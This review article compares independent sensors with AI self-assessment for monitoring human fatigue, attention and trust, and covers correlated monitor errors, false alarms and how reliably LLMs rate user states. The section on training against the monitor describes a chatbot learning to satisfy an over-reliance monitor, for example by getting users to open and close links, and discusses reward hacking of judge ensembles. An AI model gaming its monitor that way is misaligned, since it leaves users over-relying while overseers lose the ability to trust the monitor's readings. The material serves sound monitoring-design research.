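# Independent sensors versus self-assessment for monitoring human state in human-AI collaboration

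## What is monitored and who does the monitoring

Human-state monitoring in human-AI collaboration means estimating a person's attention, fatigue or trust while they work with an AI system. The person may be a driver in a self-steering car, a pilot, a doctor considering an AI's suggested diagnosis, or someone talking to a chatbot. In many of these settings the person is responsible for catching the AI's mistakes, and will catch fewer of them when drowsy, distracted or too trusting. The estimate can come from the generating system, which is the AI whose work the person relies on, or from an independent monitor, which is a sensor or detector outside that system.

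Suppose a programmer is still fixing code with a chatbot at one in the morning. The chatbot has the text of the conversation and little else. If the messages get shorter and contain more typos, it may infer that the programmer is tired and suggest stopping for the night. A camera mounted on the screen has no access to the conversation, but it films the programmer's eyes, and its software measures how much of the time the eyelids are nearly shut. Both systems may classify the programmer as tired, using entirely different evidence.

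*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes complaints from hundreds of users that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, kept telling them to get some rest, in one case at 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Outside experts guessed that the cause was phrases learned from training text, hidden instructions, or a conversation that had nearly reached the limit on how much text the model can process. The reporting does not show that Claude had detected tiredness in any user. A chatbot can evidently comment on a user's state without having estimated it, whereas a camera's reading, though it can also be wrong, depends on the user's eyelids.

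### Attention, fatigue and trust

Nobody can directly observe states such as fatigue and trust. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a reference work from the US Army Research Laboratory, compares estimating them to a problem in control engineering. An engineer infers a robot's state (its position and orientation) from the gyroscope or accelerometer readings it produces. Researchers can similarly infer fatigue or trust from heartbeats or button presses, but the link between state and signal is much looser and varies between people and tasks.

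Attention here means staying focused on a task over a long period and noticing the signals that matter in it. Psychologists call this sustained attention or vigilance. The longer people watch for signals, the more slowly and less accurately they detect them, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. An observer can record where a person's eyes point, how fast the person responds to events and how many events they miss, but can only infer whether the person takes in what they are looking at.

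Fatigue has more than one definition. Neubauer and colleagues treat it as a neurophysiological state in which a person feels tired or drowsy, or has a reduced capacity to function. They also cite Brown's 1994 definition, a "subjectively experienced disinclination to continue performing the task at hand". A person is the best authority on a disinclination they feel, but can be wrong about whether they have lost capacity. Poor sleep, the time of day and the task itself can all cause fatigue. Long stretches of heavy demand cause active fatigue, while monotonous work with little to do, such as hours beside an automated system, causes passive fatigue. An AI that works well therefore tends to cause passive fatigue in its supervisor. Drooping eyelids, a slower heart rate and slower reactions are observable, but the reduced capacity is not observable until performance drops, which is late for a warning.

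Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) starts from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Observers see only whether the person relies on the system, by following its advice or leaving it in control. In a model the paper takes from Mayer, people rely on a system only if their trust outweighs the risk they perceive, so the same trust can produce different behavior on a quiet road and in heavy traffic. Workload also affects reliance, because a busy operator may leave the system in control for lack of time to check it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks highly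 of it.

Trust also differs from attention and fatigue in that more of it is better only if the system deserves it, whereas a supervisor nearly always benefits from more attention and less fatigue. The goal is therefore trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output, or delegating to it, beyond what its reliability warrants. A fatigue monitor can work with data about the person alone, but an over-reliance monitor also requires data on the system's reliability, which may be unknown for a new kind of task.

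### The signals

No monitor can measure a person's state directly, so each one measures a proxy for it. The table lists the main proxies. Neubauer and colleagues catalog the bodily signals, and Kohn and colleagues catalog the behavioral ones.

| Signal | What a monitor records | What it stands in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and how long they rest there | Attention; also distrust, since people keep checking a system they doubt | A person can look without taking anything in |
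| Eyelids | The share of time the eyes are more than 80% closed, known as PERCLOS | Drowsiness | Misses a person who is wide-eyed and bored |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute, and how much the gap between beats varies | Fatigue (slower, more variable); stress and workload (faster, less variable) | Posture, breathing, movement and fitness also change it |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, through the skin's electrical conductivity | Arousal | Cannot tell attention from anxiety or anger |
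| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Drowsiness, which strengthens the slow waves | Blinks and muscle movements drown a weak signal |
| Language and voice | Word choice, speech tempo, pitch | Emotion, engagement, tiredness | Personal style and the topic also change it |
| Behavior | Takeovers, acceptance of advice, checking, delegation, reaction time | Trust and lapses of attention | Workload and risk also change it |

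Someone has to choose a cutoff to classify a person's state from any of these signals, and moving the cutoff changes who counts as tired even if nothing about the people has changed. For PERCLOS, one convention from 1994 classifies a person as drowsy at 15% or more, awake at 7.5% or less, and "questionable" in between.

Laboratory experiments typically induce a state and measure how a signal changes, for example by tiring people out and recording the fall in their heart rate. Monitoring requires the reverse, inferring the state from the signal, and a low heart rate is good evidence of fatigue only if not much else lowers it. Neubauer and colleagues warn against assuming that the first relationship justifies the second inference. Most of these signals respond to several states, and most states show up in several signals. They recommend combining signals. A slow heartbeat by itself may mean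 that someone is sitting comfortably, but when it occurs with drooping eyelids and stronger slow waves, there are fewer explanations other than fatigue.

Practical constraints often determine the choice of monitoring method before accuracy is considered. EEG needs electrodes on the head, which a laboratory volunteer may tolerate but an office worker probably will not. Moghaddam and Alipour note in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that logs of clicks, edits and reliance are inexpensive and intrude less on privacy than cameras and microphones do. Unlike a heart monitor, such logs also record the collaboration itself.

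### Who produces the estimate

When the generating system estimates its user's state, it is assessing itself, because it is in effect judging one half of its own collaboration. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) describes how interactive systems used to ask people about their state, while language models now predict it from the conversation. Designers who act on these predictions assume, usually without saying so, that a change in the score reflects a change in the user rather than an unstable measurement.

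Self-assessment is further complicated because the user's messages are replies to the generating system's own, so the system influences the evidence it uses to judge the user's state. A curt answer may come from a tired user or from one annoyed by a bad suggestion. To tell the two apart, the system would have to recognize that its suggestion was bad, and if it could do that reliably, it presumably would not have made the suggestion.

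An independent monitor is at least partly outside this exchange. It may be an eye tracker, a wristband, a camera in a car or a separate program that reads the interaction logs.

The remaining source is self-report, a person's own statement of how attentive, tired or trusting they are, usually given through a questionnaire or a rating scale. It is inexpensive and easy to add to almost any task. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) adopts Scharowski and Perrig's view that questionnaires are the right way to measure trust as an attitude, and behavioral measures the right way to measure reliance.

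Self-report also often serves as the ground truth against which researchers check the other two sources. To find out whether a chatbot can recognize a bored user, or whether skin conductance tracks trust, researchers usually ask the user and compare. But self-report has its own faults. Neubauer and colleagues note that people cannot always judge their own thoughts and feelings, may hold back on sensitive subjects, and normally answer from memory. Kohn and colleagues add that many researchers write their own trust questions without validating them, so two studies of "trust" may have measured different things. Asking more often would reduce the reliance on memory, but each question interrupts the task and may wake up a person whose drowsiness is being measured.

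The choice of ground truth limits what an evaluation can find. Suppose a camera flags a man as drowsy and he reports feeling fine. If self-report is the ground truth, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm, even if he was nodding off. Such an evaluation cannot credit a monitor for detecting states that people don't notice in themselves, although detecting them is a large part of the reason for having a monitor.

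Researchers can measure fatigue and attention without relying on self-report. The Psychomotor Vigilance Test measures sleepiness through reaction times, and an experimenter can plant events in a task and count how many a person misses. These tests fit the definition of fatigue as lost capacity better than the definition of it as a feeling. Trust has no comparable test. To check an estimate of trust, a researcher can ask the person or observe their behavior, which workload and risk also affect.

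### Four ways of being independent

A monitor can be independent in its signal, its model, the interests of whoever runs it, or its authority to act, and it can have one kind of independence without the others.

A monitor has an independent signal if it uses data that the generating system neither produces nor shapes, such as the eyelid camera's images. A second language model that reads the transcript of the same conversation lacks an independent signal. If the user habitually writes tersely, both models may mistake this for fatigue.

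Independence of the model concerns the software that turns the signal into an estimate. How much a monitor adds depends heavily on whether it makes the same errors as the system it checks. If a developer gives the chatbot's own model a new prompt and asks it to rate the user, the monitor keeps whatever blind spots that model has. A model from another company, trained on different data, is a better candidate, though the two may still share errors if they learned from similar text.

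The operator's interests affect where it sets the cutoff and what it does with inconvenient results. Claude's sleep reminders show how hard it is for outsiders to judge those interests. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) collects users' theories about the reminders. Some users traced them to Anthropic's published principles, under which Claude should pay attention to user wellbeing, and others suspected that the company was saving on computing costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both explanations unlikely. Still, a company that earns more the longer people stay has a reason to set the cutoff for "tired" high, a company short of computing capacity has a reason to set it low, and the user sees the same friendly message in both cases.

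A monitor's authority is its power to make something happen. A monitor with no authority may only write to a log that an engineer reads the following week, so it can record an accident but not prevent it, however accurate its signal. Other monitors warn the person, or form part of a closed loop, in which the estimate changes what the system does, for instance by handing a task back or slowing the car. Moghaddam and Alipour find that developers build and test most sensing without such a loop, and reward it for accurate estimates with little regard for how the estimates are used.

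A carmaker might sell a car that steers itself on the highway and has an infrared camera to watch the driver's eyes. The camera's signal is independent because it comes from the driver's face, while the steering software uses data from the road. The model that interprets the images may also be independent, if an outside supplier trained it. But the carmaker decides how long a driver can look away before a warning goes off, and it knows that customers dislike warnings. If the software can also keep steering whatever the camera detects, the monitor lacks authority as well as independent interests.

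## How much a separate monitor can add

A separate monitor may catch what the generating system overlooks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace this reasoning to the old belief that two heads are better than one. Aircraft designers apply it when they install several instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. In the case of the tired programmer, the chatbot looks for signs of tiredness in the messages and the camera looks for them in the eyelids. If each misses 10% of the occasions when the programmer is tired, both will miss only 1% (10% of 10%), provided that the two sets of misses are unrelated.

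### The chance that both miss

Consider only the moments when a person really is tired or inattentive. Let m₁ be the share of these that the first monitor misses, and m₂ the share that the second misses. Define X₁ as 1 when the first monitor misses and 0 when it does not, and X₂ likewise for the second. Both miss when X₁X₂ equals 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of X₁X₂. That average equals m₁m₂ plus the covariance of X₁ and X₂. The covariance in turn equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, which are √(m₁(1−m₁)) and √(m₂(1−m₂)). Hence:

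P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁) · m₂(1−m₂))

If both miss rates are 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0, both monitors miss 1% of the time, and the second catches 90% of the first one's misses. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5% of the time, and the second catches only 45% of the first one's misses. With ρ = 1, it catches none of them.

Correlation between two monitors' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. Two monitors that each miss 1% of lapses would both miss about one lapse in 200 if their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would therefore underestimate the joint rate by a factor of about 50.

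### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a voting mechanism picks the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test of whether such programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

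Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that multiple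 versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that they are useless.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically why programs written separately may not fail independently. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it, a measure of the input's difficulty. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ). The first term is the joint failure rate if failures were independent, and the second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

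The same problem arises when monitoring people, because some tired people are harder to detect than others. Suppose four out of five tired people have drooping eyelids, and an eyelid camera always detects them. The fifth stares ahead wide-eyed, and the camera misses that person half the time, so its overall miss rate is 10%. If a similar camera from another supplier is added, and its errors within the wide-eyed group are unrelated to the first camera's, both cameras will miss one-fifth times one-quarter, or 5%, of tired people. This is five times the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest, even though neither supplier copied the other.

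A second monitor adds more if it tends to miss different people from the first. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and found that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. Their model replaces the variance in difficulty with a covariance, which depends on whether the inputs that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the other. Suppose the second monitor measures reaction times instead of eyelids, and misses half of some other fifth of tired people. If the two groups overlap only by chance, the joint miss rate falls to 1%. If they don't overlap at all, it is zero. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, likewise showed that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together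 less often than they would if their failures were independent. A different signal is therefore likely to add more than a different supplier.

Testing can reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If two suppliers tune their cameras on the same recordings of drowsy drivers, both may correct the same errors and still miss the same cases.

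### Correlated errors between language models

For a chatbot company, the easiest second monitor to add is another language model that reads the same conversation. Recent studies suggest that these models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

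*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured how correlated models' errors are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), converts this correlation (ρ) and the number of judges (n) into an equivalent number of independent judges, here about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

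*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an even higher correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68, from only 400 items). At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, the joint-miss formula predicts that two such models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

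Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight ones. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among six leading and five smaller models was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. A monitor with unrelated errors can still make a combined judgment worse if it makes too many.

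Pairs of models also differ greatly in how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in the pair got wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer to 46.5% and another pair to 2.1%. A developer would have to measure the correlation for the pair in question, since an average over other models predicts it poorly.

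The reason the errors correlate is less clear. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the smaller models, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The paper lists shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

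If some of the human labels are wrong, the measured correlations are too high, because two judges that are both right about a mislabeled item are counted as sharing an error. Self-report would inflate the correlation between two fatigue monitors in the same way, because an inaccurate self-report can make a correct flag count as a false alarm. These studies tested judgments of text, so they show that correlation can be large but don't give a value of ρ for fatigue or trust.

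### False alarms when lapses are rare

A monitor also raises false alarms, and these can outnumber correct ones when inattention is rare. Suppose a person is inattentive 2% of the time, and a monitor has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of inattentive moments) and 95% specificity (it raises no alarm in 95% of attentive ones). In 1,000 checks, it would flag 18 of the 20 inattentive moments and 49 of the 980 attentive ones, so only about 27% of its 67 alarms would be correct. At one check a minute, an eight-hour shift would bring about nine correct alarms and 24 false ones.

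*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described this problem for collision warnings. If collisions are rare enough, even a sensitive system with few false alarms per check will mostly give false warnings. People respond by ignoring the alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier work showing that a person with an alarm system may outperform a person without one only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. In the example, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 98% for half of the alarms to be correct.

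A second monitor can reduce misses if the system raises an alarm when either monitor fires, or reduce false alarms if it does so only when both fire. The table gives the results for 10,000 checks, 200 of them made when the person was inattentive, using two monitors like the one above. The correlation applies to both their misses and their false alarms.

| Rule | Lapses caught (of 200) | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
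|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Either fires, ρ = 0 | 198 | 956 | 17% |
| Both fire, ρ = 0 | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Either fires, ρ = 0.5 | 189 | 723 | 21% |
| Both fire, ρ = 0.5 | 171 | 257 | 40% |

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm removes most false alarms but misses more lapses. The benefit is considerably smaller when the monitors' errors are correlated, because the second monitor often repeats the first one's false alarm. Whether to require both monitors or act on either one depends on what an alarm does. If it turns on a small dashboard light, acting on either may be justified, since a false alarm does the driver little harm. If it stops the car at the roadside, the designer has more reason to require both.

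### What a separate monitor does not know

A monitor that is separate from the generating system also has less information to work with. Boeing faced a similar trade-off with its 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the company decided against multiple versions of the software because keeping them separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important defense against errors in the requirements. Airbus, by contrast, used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340.

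The information a separate human-state monitor lacks is mostly about the work. If a programmer looks away from the screen for a minute, a camera may record a lapse of attention, while the chatbot's record shows that it had just asked the programmer to read an error message on another machine. The conversation may also contain direct evidence of the person's state that a camera can't pick up, such as a remark about having slept for three hours.

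The generating system may also have information about its own uncertainty. Suppose a doctor reads an AI's suggested diagnosis for two seconds and accepts it. An eye tracker can time the glance, but whether two seconds is enough depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. If the AI gave almost equal probability to a second diagnosis, two seconds was probably too short. Separating the monitor from the AI is therefore a bigger disadvantage for detecting over-reliance than for detecting fatigue, since drooping eyelids mean much the same whatever the diagnosis.

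A designer can recover some of this context by sending the monitor a description of the task and the AI's confidence in each answer. However, the confidence figure makes the monitor less independent. If the AI reports high confidence in a wrong answer, the monitor receives a sign that all is well just when the doctor most needs to check. The task description carries less of this risk, because the doctor is choosing a drug dose, for example, whether or not the AI's suggestion is right.

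### Training against the monitor

The calculations above treat each monitor's miss rate as fixed, but it can rise if a developer trains the generating system against the monitor's output. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot whenever an over-reliance monitor flags nothing. The chatbot might earn the reward by helping users check its answers, or by changing only the behavior the monitor measures. If the monitor counts how often users accept advice without opening the sources, the chatbot could learn to get users to click on a link and close it again. The monitor would then record fewer problems while users relied on the chatbot as much as before.

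Suppose the chatbot starts with 100 habits that encourage over-reliance, and the monitor can detect 90 of them. If training removes those 90, users are better off, but the share of harmful habits that the monitor misses rises from 10% to 100%. If training instead replaces the 90 with harmful habits that the monitor can't detect, users are no better off. The monitor raises no alarms in either case, so the developer can no longer learn much from the absence of alarms.

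Researchers call this exploitation of a flawed score reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) considers whether a panel of language-model judges is harder to exploit than a single judge. Averaging their scores reduces errors specific to one judge but leaves the errors they all share. Without further assumptions, the developer cannot detect those shared errors from the judges' scores alone, and so needs an outside reference.

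A physical sensor offers some protection, because a chatbot can change an eyelid reading only by affecting the person. But bright screens and sudden sounds can open a tired person's eyes without restoring much capacity. As a precaution, the developer can keep a second monitor out of training and regularly check both monitors against planted errors or reaction-time tests. The developer would also have to avoid using the second monitor's score to choose between versions of the chatbot, since repeated selection can exploit a monitor's blind spots much as training does.

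## Language models that rate their users' states

A developer who wants a chatbot to estimate its user's state can ask it to. The model has already read the conversation, so it needs no camera or wristband, and the developer can add a new state by describing it in a sentence. This usually makes self-assessment the cheapest form of monitoring. But if a model rates the same conversation differently each time, the differences can't come from the user, and a chatbot that acts on the rating is partly responding to noise.

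### Repeating the same rating four times

Krzemińska and colleagues at the telecom company Orange in Warsaw measured this noise. They cut 15 anonymized call-center conversations, 52 minutes in total, into 552 segments. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can all process Polish speech, each rated every segment four times under identical conditions. The researchers gave each model both the recording and an accurate transcript so that differences in transcription could not affect the results.

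The ratings covered 213 metrics, from simple counts, such as the number of words or questions in a turn, to interpretations, such as how positive the speaker felt or how likely the conversation was to escalate. The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in a metric's scores that comes from differences between segments rather than between runs on the same segment. It is 1 if all four runs agree exactly on every segment and about 0 if the scores are pure noise. They classed 0.9 or more as excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

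A metric met their criteria if its single scores had excellent reliability in all three models. Only 31 of the 213 metrics (14.6%) met them, and 26 had poor reliability in all three. The table gives some examples. An estimate slightly below zero means the same as zero.

| What the model rated | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
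| Risk that the call will escalate | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| How positive the speaker's emotion is | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| Speaker's openness, as a personality trait | 0.989 | 0.736 | 0.999 |
| User's average response time | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.845 |
| Emotional state, judged from the voice | 0.453 | 0.265 | 0.633 |
| Empathy shown by the company's adviser | 0.366 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Change in how positive the emotion is since the last turn | 0.052 | −0.032 | 0.254 |

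Most of the metrics that passed were counts and lengths, which an ordinary program can compute exactly. The researchers classed many of these as engagement metrics, but a stable count of a caller's words doesn't show that a model can tell whether the caller is engaged. A few interpretive metrics also passed, including the risk of escalation and how closely the two speakers' emotional tone matched. The models' stated confidence in their estimates of a speaker's conscientiousness passed too, but the estimates themselves did not, because their reliability was only 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

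Many acoustic metrics failed, including loudness and pitch, which audio software can measure directly. Changes in emotion from one turn to the next were among the least repeatable metrics. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, which has to detect changes such as a person getting tired. Of these metrics, arousal (how activated a person is) is probably the closest to alertness. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged arousal from the text with a reliability of 0.76, and GPT-4o audio did so with a reliability of 0.84. For the change in arousal since the last turn, the reliabilities were −0.05 and 0.17.

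Part of the drop may come from subtracting one score from another. A person's mood usually carries over from one turn to the next, so the subtraction removes most of what the two scores have in common and leaves the errors. If each score has reliability r, and successive scores correlate at c, the reliability of the change is (r − c)/(1 − c). With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, it is only 0.5. The models also had to calculate the changes themselves, which may have added arithmetic errors.

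A company that uses only one of the three models needs a metric to pass only in that model. Reliability was excellent for 126 metrics in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 88 in GPT-4o audio and 46 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the company would have to repeat the test whenever it updated the model, because a newer version can be less repeatable. Of 12 metrics used for personalization, mostly estimates of personality, 11 had excellent reliability in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only four did in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

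Switching models can also change what a score means. Krzemińska and colleagues compared different models' scores on the 31 metrics that passed. All three pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on only nine, which for a numerical metric meant a typical difference of no more than 5% of its range. On five others, all three pairs differed by more than the researchers considered acceptable. If a developer set a cutoff for one of those five using one model's scores, another model could flag a very different set of callers, even if both models gave repeatable scores.

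### Why averages look better

The researchers calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation. One describes a single score, and the other describes the average of all k runs (here k = 4):

ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1)MS_W)

ICC(3,k) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

MS_B, the mean square between segments, grows as the segments' average scores move further apart. MS_W, the mean square within segments, measures how much the runs' scores for the same segment differ. Let V be the variance from real differences between segments and E the variance from noise. On average, MS_W equals E and MS_B equals kV + E. With these values, the formulas reduce to V/(V + E) for a single score and V/(V + E/k) for the average. Averaging four runs therefore divides E by four and leaves V unchanged.

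If a single score has reliability R, the average of k runs has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating of emotional state from the voice had a single-score reliability of 0.453. Averaging four runs raises this to 4 × 0.453/(1 + 3 × 0.453), or about 0.77, which moves the metric's reliability from poor to good. The number of metrics with excellent reliability in all three models rose from 31 for single scores to 89 for averaged scores.

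The reliability of 0.77 applies only to the average of several ratings. A chatbot that rates its user once before replying has a reliability of 0.45, even if its developer reports the higher figure. Suppose it flags the 10% of messages with the highest frustration scores, and the scores follow a bell curve. At a reliability of 0.45, a second run on the same messages would repeat only about 29% of the flags. Even at 0.9, which Krzemińska and colleagues call excellent, it would repeat about 69%.

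Averaging can make almost any metric look stable. A metric with a single-score reliability of only 0.1 would reach about 0.92 when averaged over 100 runs. A developer could run the model several times before each reply and use the average, but this takes more computation, and Krzemińska and colleagues consider it less feasible for live systems. Averaging also removes only random error, so if a model consistently mistakes terse messages for tired ones, the average of 100 runs will still contain that error.

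Krzemińska and colleagues therefore distinguish between using scores in real time and analyzing them later. A live system acts on one score for one person, so the relevant reliability is that of a single score. An analyst might want to know whether calls with low emotion scores tend to end in low customer satisfaction. Noise weakens this relationship but does not necessarily hide it. If emotion and satisfaction had a true correlation of 0.5, and the emotion scores had a reliability of 0.45, the analyst would see a correlation of about 0.34 (0.5 × √0.45) and could detect it with enough calls. But the researchers stress that a stable average cannot justify a decision a system has already made from one score.

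The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, so the proportion of metrics that pass could be quite different for current models. The callers were talking to human advisers, and people may express frustration or boredom differently when talking to a chatbot. Fifteen calls is also a small sample. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the segments differ, so if nearly all of the callers were calm, even a little noise would produce a low figure.

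Most importantly, repeatable ratings can still be inaccurate. A model that rated every curt caller as angry would be perfectly repeatable and often wrong. Krzemińska and colleagues chose not to test accuracy because, they argued, human judgments of such states are not a stable reference either. Low repeatability does limit accuracy, however, because a score that is mostly noise can't closely track anything.

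### Accuracy against what users report

Some of the evidence on accuracy favors the models. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schlegel and colleagues in which language models answered 81% of questions on emotional intelligence tests correctly, compared with 56% for people. They also cite work by Cao and Kosinski in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with the average human rating and barely changed over ten repetitions. Neither task closely resembles monitoring, though. An emotional intelligence test has an answer key, and a model may have read a great deal about a public figure. ChatGPT-4's ratings did match human ratings more closely for better-known people.

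A more direct test is to ask users how they feel during a conversation and compare their answers with a model's estimates. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 conversations between 11 American adults and a pool of eight chatbots. The participants could mark any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words, such as "nervous", and an intensity rating. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the transcripts turn by turn and predicted the marks.

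The models did badly at this. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's predicted emotions that were correct with the share of the participants' emotions that it found, and has a maximum of 1. Ten of the models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.106. With partial credit for near misses, such as "jittery" in place of "nervous", the best score was only 0.278. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct, because marking was optional and participants could leave out emotions they felt.

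The models did about as well as people on other tasks, which involved predicting participants' answers to yes-or-no questions about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. The models were right 77–83% of the time, and three people who tried the same task on seven of the conversations were right 74–81% of the time. A chatbot may therefore be fairly good at predicting what kind of reply a user wants even though it can't name what the user is feeling. That may be enough for a writing assistant, but a monitor has to estimate the user's state.

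The models also tended to do worst where a monitor would be most useful. With partial credit, Lubrano and colleagues found that the models averaged 0.195 when the participant's mood was worse after the conversation and 0.287 when it had improved. The average was 0.202 for participants with a mental health diagnosis and 0.310 for the others, and all 11 models scored lower for those with a diagnosis. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so this difference may partly reflect those individuals. Giving the models a psychological profile of the participant and their mood before the conversation did not improve most models' overall scores.

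*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models with another kind of self-report. Models filled in emotion words that had been removed from Reddit posts in which people had described their own feelings. The models' choices matched the original words poorly.

Training a model for the task may help. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had models predict the emotion a user would show in their next message. GPT-5.5 was right 36.4% of the time, while a much smaller model that they trained on about 150,000 examples was right 77.6% of the time. But the correct answers came from an automated labeling process, not from the users. The same process produced the smaller model's training labels, so some of that model's advantage may come from learning patterns specific to that process.

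These studies concern emotion, and their results may not carry over to fatigue or trust. Trust is particularly awkward to test this way because asking about it can disturb the conversation. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), participants writing with a language model rated their trust in it after each exchange. Most said that giving the ratings had not affected how they used the model, but some found it distracting and became more self-conscious about their choices.

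### Rating a user whom the model has influenced

The models in the Orange study rated people who were talking to someone else, and those in AttuneBench rated transcripts of conversations with a pool of other chatbots. A self-assessing chatbot has taken part in the conversation it rates, and may have told the user how it rated their state. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that a system was analyzing their messages stopped writing spontaneously and adjusted their style. If a chatbot tells a programmer that they seem tired, the next few messages may be longer and more careful only because the programmer wants to prove it wrong.

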